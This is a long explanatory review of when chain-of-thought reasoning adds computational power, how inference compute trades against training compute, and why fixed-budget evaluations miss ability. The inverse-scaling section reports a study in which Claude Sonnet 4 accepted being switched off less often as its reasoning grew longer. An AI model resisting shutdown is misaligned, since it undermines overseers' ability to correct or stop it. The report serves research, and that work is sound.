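The chain for a list of n items has n lines, and each line depends only on the line above it and one item from the list. Five objects have 120 arrangements and 120 rearrangements, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every possible step, and even a very shallow network can hold it.

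A deeper model can write fewer lines. The trained 24-layer transformers in the previous section could follow about 310 permutations in a single pass. In principle, such a model could write down only every 300th arrangement and finish a list of 1,000 permutations in four lines.

### Four tasks with and without a chain

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers of various depths on four tasks. The models used vectors of 512 numbers and trained for a million steps, each with 64 new examples. They were trained to give only the answer in one version and to write a chain of reasoning first in another.

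A chain also gives the model more training labels, and these could explain an improvement even if serial depth didn't. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a third version to predict the same intermediate results, which they call hints, without receiving them as input.

| Task | What the chain contains | Without a chain | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add numbers modulo 2 or 7 | Running total | Shallow models manage moderate lengths, and one layer is enough for modulo 2 | Better, especially on long inputs |
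| Compose permutations of five objects | Running arrangement | Mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5 | Solved |
| Square a number n times modulo a prime | Result of each squaring | Hard to learn | Solved, and one layer is enough in principle |
| Evaluate a circuit | Value of each gate | Much worse, especially with few layers | Solved once the depth passes a small threshold |

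The last three tasks are the ones theorists believe are beyond constant depth. For repeated squaring, the evidence is a conjecture from cryptography that even a huge number of processors cannot do it much faster than one squaring at a time. On all three tasks, the models with chains did better than those with hints, and the gap was largest for the shallowest models. So the models benefited from reading the intermediate results, not just from learning to predict them.

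Addition modulo 7 fits the theory less neatly. It is in TC0, so a single pass should be enough, but the chain of thought helped there too.

### How many tokens does a problem need?

The result about log n tokens already gives a weak lower bound, since any problem outside TC0 needs more than log n tokens. Two later papers prove much stronger bounds for particular problems, but both proofs require a simplified model of the transformer.

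In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that every attention head reads exactly one position. They prove, without relying on any conjecture, that three tasks take a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input: deciding whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd (the parity problem), finding the median of a list, and computing the middle digit of a product. Finding a path through a graph takes a chain of thought about as long as the graph's list of links.

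A head that reads one position at a time doesn't always need n steps to take in n bits. For example, a single such head can compute the AND of all n bits without any chain, because it only has to find a 0 if there is one, and where it looks can depend on the entire input.

The proof for parity first fixes some of the input bits so that they draw the attention of every head. Every number in the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing those few bits for each written token determines the entire chain, and therefore the answer. If the chain is much shorter than n, some input bits are still free. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

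Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded at every length with the full chain, which gives the running parity after each bit. When the researchers kept only every k-th step, the models still succeeded for k up to about 3.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, start from a limit on communication. If one cuts the input in two at any point, their model lets only a short summary of the first part and a few of its tokens reach the second part during each step. They prove that three problems then need a number of tokens at least proportional to the input size:

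- deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros
- deciding whether two numbers in a list and the last number add up to a multiple of a given number
- deciding whether a path through a graph exists

Different problems are hard in the two models. Parity takes about n tokens in Amiri and colleagues' model but none in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, where one bit is enough to summarise the first part of the input. Computing a majority takes about n tokens in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, but a TC0 circuit does it with one gate. So neither result proves that a real transformer needs a chain this long. Amiri and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a more realistic model allows much shorter chains that training can still find.

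Real models behave roughly as the bounds suggest. Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on their three problems at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 examples of each. Accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew when reasoning was switched off, but was nearly perfect at every effort setting when it was on. The number of reasoning tokens grew about linearly with problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for the first two problems at size 101, far more than the theory requires.

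They also switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer within a word limit. Limits of 50 and 100 words only partly restored accuracy on the second and third problems, but a limit of 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy at size 101. If the required length grows with the size of the problem, any fixed limit will fail at some size, however well a developer trains the model to be brief.

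A longer input does not always require a longer chain of reasoning. In pointer chasing, each number in a list gives the position of the next number to look up. Tomlinson and colleagues show that following k pointers takes k tokens, whether the list has a hundred entries or a million.

### Filler tokens and loops

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, that replace a chain of thought. They add columns to the grid from the first section, which lets the model do more work in parallel. But their content is known in advance, so the software can process all of them in one forward pass, and no result returns to the first layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes computation as "wider" with filler and deeper with a chain of thought.

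Fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC0, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that they can solve all of them. This is consistent with experiments in which filler improved a model's answers, because many useful problems are in TC0.

In Amiri and colleagues' stricter model, filler dots are a very poor replacement for a chain of reasoning. Computing the parity of n bits takes about n tokens of real reasoning, but the number of dots needed grows faster than any polynomial in n. In their experiments with trained models, dots also helped much less than a real chain, even when there were far more dots than input bits.

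These theorems concern the worst case, so a model without a chain could still be right on 99.9% of inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. If dots, or anything else that does not depend on the chain's contents, replace a finished chain, the model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling. This holds for every transformer, however it was trained.

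If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as conjectured, then on long random lists of the 60 even permutations of five objects, a model without a written chain can do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. He and colleagues trained transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 permutations. Models trained to write a chain solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models that had never learned to write a chain did well on short lists and failed on longer ones, though deeper models could handle longer lists before failing.

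Looping, by contrast, adds real depth. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the log n loops in their constructions achieve more than log n written tokens can. A loop feeds the full vectors at every position back to the bottom of the network, while a written token feeds back only one choice from the vocabulary.

For a list of 1,000 permutations, the looped construction takes 89 layer steps in a row, while a four-layer model that writes all 1,000 arrangements takes about 4,000. The looped model does more total work because it runs its 89 layers at all 1,000 positions. That makes 89,000 layer runs, compared with about 8,000 for the four-layer model. The looped model is also much harder to oversee, because its intermediate arrangements exist only as vectors.

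According to the review *Looped Transformers* (2026), a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens and a number of loops that grows as (log n)^d can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, a class defined like TC0 except that the circuits may have a depth of about (log n)^d. All problems in these classes are still parallel in the sense of the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, while a written chain of polynomial length is enough to solve every problem in P.

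### What training finds

Parity is the standard example of a function that a transformer can represent but rarely learns. It lies in TC0, and researchers have hand-built transformers that compute it in one pass. Trained transformers still fail at it on long inputs unless they use a chain of thought.

Amiri and colleagues explain this through sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Flipping any bit changes the parity. A transformer can represent such a function only with weights so finely balanced that a tiny change ruins the result, and training rarely produces such weights. Writing out the running parity after each bit removes the difficulty, because each written token depends only on the previous parity and the next bit.

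The same thing happens in multiplication, which also lies in TC0. Amiri and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply 12-digit numbers without a chain of thought. It got the first and last digits of the product right but often missed the middle ones, which depend on the most input digits.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports this with a mathematical guarantee about how well transformers learn parity. The guarantee is far better with a chain of thought than without one. So a chain can help both by adding serial depth that the network lacks and by breaking a hard-to-learn function into easy pieces. The second effect would also explain Li and colleagues' result on modular addition.

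Models also have to learn to write a useful chain. Li and colleagues supplied the correct chains during training, but developers of reasoning models often reward only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task that amounts to following a path through a graph. A one-layer transformer can solve it step by step, but no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in one step if TC0 is smaller than NC1. Rewarding just the final answer leads the model to reason step by step on this task, but only with the right training data.

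A model may not use a method even when it can. When Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to count ones in its visible answer, it often refused to go through them one at a time, or immediately gave a wrong total. It got these problems right with its internal reasoning switched on.

### Does a chain help only on serial tasks?

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tried to test the theory on ordinary benchmarks. Kurtulush sorted five benchmarks into complexity classes and predicted that a chain of thought would help on those with high serial depth and be useless or harmful on the shallow ones. Three open models answered up to 800 questions from each benchmark, once directly and once with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval.

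| Benchmark | Assigned class | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | P-complete | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | P-complete | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | L | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | TC0 | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC (science questions) | TC0 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |

The table shows how much the chain changed accuracy, in percentage points. Chains helped greatly in mathematics but hardly at all on knowledge and science questions, where the predicted harm did not appear. The large drop for the smallest model on HumanEval remains unexplained.

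The pattern is real, but the classification behind it is flawed. Complexity classes are of little use for describing GSM8K problems, which have only two to eight steps. Even in longer versions, a plain chain of arithmetic would not be P-complete. "Double it and add 3" followed by "multiply by 5 and add 1" merges into "multiply by 10 and add 16", so neighbouring steps can be combined in pairs, as in a list of permutations. Only problems in which quantities combine in a complicated graph are as hard as evaluating a circuit.

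Kurtulush also checked the labels with another language model, which classified the kind of computation each question involved. Its classifications matched the study's labels for 96% of GSM8K questions but only 4.3% of HumanEval questions and 1.5% of ARC questions. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.29, below the preset target of 0.7. Kurtulush replies that the predictions depend only on the depth class, not on the finer label. But the model classified most HumanEval questions in the same category as the mathematics problems, and Kurtulush gives the two the same depth when calculating the correlation between depth and benefit (0.66). The correlation therefore covers only two levels of depth and shows little more than that mathematics and programming gained more than two quizzes did.

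Chains help with parity and multiplication, which are both in TC0, so membership in TC0 doesn't predict that a chain will be useless. A simpler explanation for the results on MMLU and ARC is that most of their questions depend on a fact that the model either knows or doesn't. Kurtulush adds that the models may have seen these questions in training, and that direct answers on ARC were already 82% to 95% correct, which left little room for improvement.

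The comparison within each benchmark is better evidence. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model without written reasoning correctly answered 54% of one-step problems but only 7% of those with seven or more steps (a group of just 14 problems). With written reasoning, its accuracy stayed above 90% regardless of the number of steps. Memorized answers do not explain the benefit of written reasoning, because it stayed at 60 to 65 points when the study changed the names and numbers in the problems.

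But a chain also raised this model's accuracy on one-step problems from 54% to 98%. By the study's count, these problems have almost no serial depth, and the model has 64 layers. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something else, such as making the calculation easier to learn or giving the model more tokens to compute with. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of serial depth from that of extra computation.

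He and colleagues found drops of similar size with a different method. They let open reasoning models finish their chains on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition problems, then erased the chains before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. However, a finished chain usually states the answer, so erasing it removes the answer along with the reasoning. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

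## How far can longer reasoning replace a larger model?

A small model that reasons for a long time can often match a larger model that answers quickly. In most measurements, a model trained with a tenth of the larger model's compute needs somewhat more than ten times as much inference compute to match it. This tradeoff works only over a limited range. It works best when answers are easy to check and hardly works on problems far beyond the small model's ability.

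### Curves of equal performance

A model with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations for each token of training data and about 2N for each token it generates. Training takes three times as many operations per token because it also includes a backward pass through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter.

The exchange rate is how much more inference-time compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. If we plot training compute against inference-time compute, both in powers of ten, for all the ways to reach a certain test score, the points form a curve of equal performance, and the exchange rate is its slope. Researchers usually give it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a rate of 1.2 means 10^1.2, or about 16, times as much inference-time compute.

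For a fixed level of performance, the curve of training compute against inference compute is shaped like an L with a rounded corner, and one can replace the other only around that corner. An untrained network cannot answer questions however long it runs, and even a perfectly trained one needs a forward pass for each token of its answer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the useful range at a few orders of magnitude in many cases.

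### Measurements from 2021 to 2024

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search can replace training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. The trees had 64 positions during training and between 1 and 512 in tests on a 9 × 9 board. With ten times as much training compute, a network needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position.

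Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests this is because both are forms of optimisation. Search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position the network may meet.

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson collected trade-offs of this kind for several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results, and the table gives them as factors.

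| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× |
| Prune (remove weights the model hardly uses) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Make many attempts, with a cheap way to check answers | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Make many attempts, with an expensive way to check answers | 10× | 28× |

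Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique can cut either training or inference compute about tenfold if the other increases somewhat more than tenfold.

Epoch AI uses this tradeoff to work out how a developer should divide its spending between training and inference. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit on training and 100 on running the model for all its users. At a one-for-one rate, it could raise training to 10, cut inference to 10, and get the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. In general, if the exchange rate is a, training should take a/(a + 1) of the total. At a rate of 1.2 that is 55%, so the two budgets should be similar.

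Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on the MATH competition problems, giving both models the same total compute for training and inference. A model M times larger takes M times as much compute to train and run. If the small model uses the difference for extra inference, it can use M + 3(M − 1)/R times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens.

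The allowance depends heavily on R. With M = 14, the small model gets about 258 times its normal inference compute at R = 0.16, but only about 16 times at R = 22. When R is low, the compute saved by training a smaller model is divided among fewer answers, so each answer gets more.

The small model used its compute allowance either to revise its answers or to run a search guided by a reward model, a second network that scores each step. It beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, or when R was small. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions, or when R was large. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

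The set-up used by Snell and colleagues favours the small model in two ways. The large model answered each question once, with no extra reasoning. They also sorted questions by difficulty using 2,048 attempts at each one, but did not count the computation those attempts used.

### Has the exchange rate moved?

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, appeared in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on three science and mathematics tests as an ordinary model would gain from ten times the pre-training compute.

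*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates the trade-off between training compute and reasoning length from test results of many released models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The paper gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders.

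| Source | Task | Extra inference that replaces a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones (2021) | Hex | 15× the compute |
| Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) | Several | Somewhat more than 10× the compute |
| Ruiloba Portilla (2026) | GPQA Diamond | 14× the tokens |
| Ruiloba Portilla (2026) | Questions about long documents | About 10× the tokens |

The rate seems to have hardly changed in five years. But these numbers are rough, and they do not all measure the same thing. A token from a smaller model takes less computation. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as the influential 2022 Chinchilla study recommended, the model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens with it then takes only four or five times as much computation. The released models also differ in age and training method, which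 may affect the comparison as much as their training compute does.

A cleaner comparison uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using tools for customer service. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model tends to gain more per token on harder tests, which fits Snell and colleagues' result. Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for size when the larger model gains more from the same extra tokens.

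Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release and found that newer ones scored higher for the same number of tokens. On most tests, they could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off. But scores levelled off in every period, and the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also describes sharply diminishing returns in the length of the tasks models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

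Some headline results imply that longer reasoning can make up for a much larger difference in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The small model's search relied on a separate reward model to recognise good steps, so the result may not hold for tasks where no good reward model exists.

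Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, ask what kind of model a developer should train if the model will make many attempts at each question. A single forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as 70 passes of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers fitted curves to 106 models and found that the best choice was a model much smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size, trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

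These models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Roberts and colleagues also count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so their result assumes someone can pick out the right attempt without extra work.

### What longer reasoning supplies

A longer chain of thought gives a model more serial depth and more room to try different approaches and correct its mistakes. A system can also use extra compute to sample many complete answers or search over partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes these three methods and warns against treating them as the same thing under a single budget.

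The best way to use extra inference-time computation depends on the problem. Snell and colleagues found that repeated revision was best on easy questions, where the first attempt is usually close, while hard questions often needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no strategy was always best.

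*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal et al., 2025) compared one extended chain of reasoning with a majority vote over several independent chains, using the same total number of tokens. Voting was up to 20% more accurate. Parallel chains add no serial depth beyond that of the longest chain, so a lack of serial depth was probably not what limited the models on those questions.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, that chance falls to 0.01%. If a larger model raises p from one in a million to 1%, the smaller model needs about 10,000 times as many attempts to match it.

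Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned and that does not follow from anything it knows. This fits the small gains that Kurtulush found on knowledge questions. A model with a search engine can look the fact up, but the knowledge then comes from the search and not from reasoning.

Longer reasoning also doesn't help much when the number of possibilities grows exponentially and the model has no way to narrow them down. For example, each extra letter in a random password multiplies the work of guessing it by 26, so ten times the compute isn't enough to handle even one more letter.

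A model that produces the right answer in one of several attempts may be unable to pick it out. Suppose it gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%. A majority vote over a few attempts will sometimes be right, but over thousands it will almost always be wrong. With a reliable checker, a few attempts would usually be enough. This is why Villalobos and Atkinson found such a large range for repeated attempts when checking takes little compute.

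*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a similar condition from a simplified mathematical model. Extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

### How errors add up

If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is the reliability of one step raised to the power n. A chain of a thousand steps succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each is 99.99% reliable. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets a model take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

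Checking can reduce errors as much as using a more reliable model. If a model checks each step, catches 90% of its errors and redoes those steps, the rate of uncaught errors falls to about a tenth of what it was.

| Reliability of each step | 1,000 steps succeed without checks | 1,000 steps succeed if checks catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 99% |

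If checking a step takes as many tokens as the step itself, checking every step roughly doubles the inference compute. A developer might need far more than twice the training compute to make each step ten times as reliable, so checking can be a much more efficient way to improve reliability.

Repeating the check helps only if each repeat can catch errors that earlier ones missed. If the model cannot detect a fifth of its errors, they will remain however often it checks. At 99.9% reliability per step, that leaves an uncorrected error in one step in 5,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one cannot rise above 82%. A different model or an outside tool, such as a program that tests the code, may catch what the model misses.

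How far back the model has to go after an error also matters. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can tell with certainty whether its work so far is correct. If it checks only after all 1,000 steps and starts again whenever something is wrong, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. The same model, with the same checker, needs only about 2,700 steps on average if it checks after every 100 steps and goes back to the last good checkpoint when it finds an error.

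Real reasoning is messier than this, because some errors do no harm, some steps are much harder than others, and a model may abandon a correct idea after a false alarm. The same work can also be divided into more or fewer steps. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes research in which longer chains made each step easier but gave errors more chances to accumulate, so accuracy first rose with length and then fell.

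*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that the same research found that the best chain length gets shorter as models become more capable, presumably because they can manage larger steps. The paper itself offers another explanation for errors in long chains, which is that attention has limited capacity.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one set of tests, they asked the models for a certain amount of reasoning. In another, they let each model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

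The simplest task is to count two things. The prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Another task is to predict students' grades from facts such as how long they study and sleep. The hardest is a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to work out from clues who lives where and does what.

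| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Mostly stable | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, when it chose its own length |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% with set lengths | Improved with set lengths | No clear change |
| Predicting grades, without examples | Worse with set lengths | No clear trend | Worse with set lengths |
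| Predicting grades, with examples | No change | No change | No change |
| Logic puzzles, own choice of length | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The models failed in different ways. Irrelevant details distracted the Claude models but not OpenAI's o3. When a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, however, o3 tried to apply the paradox's complicated solution. Its accuracy rose when added distractions made the paradox harder to recognise. In the grades task, Claude Opus 4 at first relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

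Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. The trends on most of their other safety questions were flat or noisy.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to mislead models because existing tests did not show the effect. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

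Another objection, from a LessWrong reader discussing *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, is that a model that gets confused on a particular attempt may both write more and answer wrongly, without the length causing the error. This is a serious problem for comparing short and long answers to the same question. It is less serious where the researchers set a reasoning budget, and Claude Opus 4 still got worse at counting with larger budgets. However, researchers can only request a length this way, and models vary in how much of the budget they use.

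*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 312 long answers from a 32-billion-parameter version of R1. In 71% of them the model explicitly reconsidered, with phrases such as "wait" or "I made a mistake", and these answers were 12% less accurate than the rest. Here too, the difficulty of the problems may explain the gap, since a model has more reason to reconsider when a problem is hard.

Some later models still show related problems. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 3.7% when it had to produce several lines of reasoning for each question, and that it got wrong 23% of the easy problems it had solved with one. However, the paper tested several attempts at each question, not one longer chain of reasoning.

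*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models by repeatedly stopping their reasoning and asking for an answer. On average across benchmarks, accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its highest point along the way. Most late steps changed nothing, and the harmful ones outnumbered the helpful ones. (Picking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the peak, so the real loss may be smaller.)

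*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) likewise finds that models often reach the right answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning. It compares normal reasoning with an ideal method that stops at the first correct answer. That method requires knowing the answer in advance, so the gap between the two is an upper limit on what a real stopping rule could gain.

These studies tested models from 2025, so they do not show whether the frontier models of late 2026 still lose accuracy this way. Developers could reduce the problem by training models to stop sooner, but traps like those of Gema and colleagues may need a different remedy, because the model's initial answer to them is better than the one it reaches after longer reasoning.

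### The falling price of a given score

The exchange rate measures how many more tokens a smaller model needs, but not whether they are affordable. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

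The rate at which prices fall varies by task, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles to 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. It is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can at first charge extra for a new ability, until competition brings the price down. Other estimates differ widely. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median fall of 73-fold a year on a different collection of tests, while an estimate cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) is 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only about 3-fold on AIME.

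If costs fall 13-fold a year, a result that costs 14 times too much today becomes affordable in about a year. A lack of training compute can therefore delay an ability for only a limited time, provided that longer reasoning can produce it at all.

However, a user's total bill might not fall with the price if they also switch to a better model or have it reason for longer.

### Turning reasoning back into training

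Part of the fall in price comes from training models on the results of compute-intensive reasoning. AlphaZero worked this way in 2017. Its network plays better with tree search than without it, so the program trains the network on games played with search. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. In Jones's experiments, networks that began with random moves learned to play perfectly on a 9 × 9 Hex board in about three hours on one graphics card.

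Developers do something similar with language models through reinforcement learning. The model writes many chains of thought for a problem, a grader marks the answers, and training makes the successful chains more likely. If the model solved a problem in one attempt out of twenty before training and in most attempts afterwards, users no longer have to repeat the search that the developer ran during training.

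Distillation transfers such gains to a smaller model, the student, by training it to predict the reasoning that a large model, the teacher, writes out on many problems. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared students trained on written reasoning with students trained on ordinary answers. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning student with 3 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 14 billion. On multiple-choice tests, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning student came within 4 to 5 percentage points of a teacher about 17 times its size.

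These methods make training and inference compute harder to separate. Suppose a developer uses a model with N parameters to generate eight chains for each one it keeps, then trains a model of the same size on the chains it keeps. Generating the chains takes 8 × 2N = 16N operations for each token kept, and training on that token takes 6N. Inference therefore accounts for about 73% of the compute used to make the new model.

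*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment from inference inside a laboratory's training programme. The difference matters for rules based on training compute, such as the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team has proposed. If longer reasoning only helped users who paid for it each time, diminishing returns would limit how much it could improve a model below that threshold. But longer reasoning may also produce better training data, in which case each round can start from a stronger model.

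Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop exist, but finds no direct evidence that laboratories are running it repeatedly. Model size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation has fallen by about half every 15 months, so generating data with these models takes less compute. But Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a size below which a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks, even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up its capacity.

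## What do tests run at a fixed compute budget miss?

Most tests of AI agents give the model a fixed budget of tokens for each task. When a model fails, the task may have been too hard for it, or it may have run out of tokens. A single score therefore measures only how well the model does at that budget. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. A similar problem affects laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate, because training compute does not show how long a model will reason in use.

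### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They ran five benchmarks on three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also reused AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. The models in those tests, ten in one and five in the other, included Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The study covers twelve models in total, all of which now have successors.

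| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change real software so that it passes tests | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
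| HealthBench (hard questions) | Respond well in medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Find a hidden string by exploiting a security flaw | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

The lowest input limit among these models was about 200,000 tokens. Context compaction let attempts run longer. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier part.

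The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. To prevent endless loops, another model compared the latest submissions, and the software ended the attempt if three or more in a row meant the same thing.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions, 23,880 attempts in all. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. With correctness feedback, it was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. The cybersecurity tests used only correctness feedback.

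### A score for every budget

McFadyen and colleagues plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it had used. For each attempt, they recorded the best score and the number of tokens at which the model first reached it. The attempt counts as 0 at budgets below that number and as its best score at budgets from that number up. The curve shows the average over all attempts at each budget.

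Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. One succeeds after 0.5 million tokens, one after 3 million, one after 8 million, and one never does. The success rate therefore rises to 25% at 0.5 million tokens, 50% at 3 million and 75% at 8 million. A test with a 1-million-token budget would show only the 25%.

This kind of curve cannot fall, because an attempt keeps its best score even if the model later replaces a good answer with a bad one. Users usually see only one answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct solutions.

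To see whether a curve was still rising at the token cap, the researchers measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

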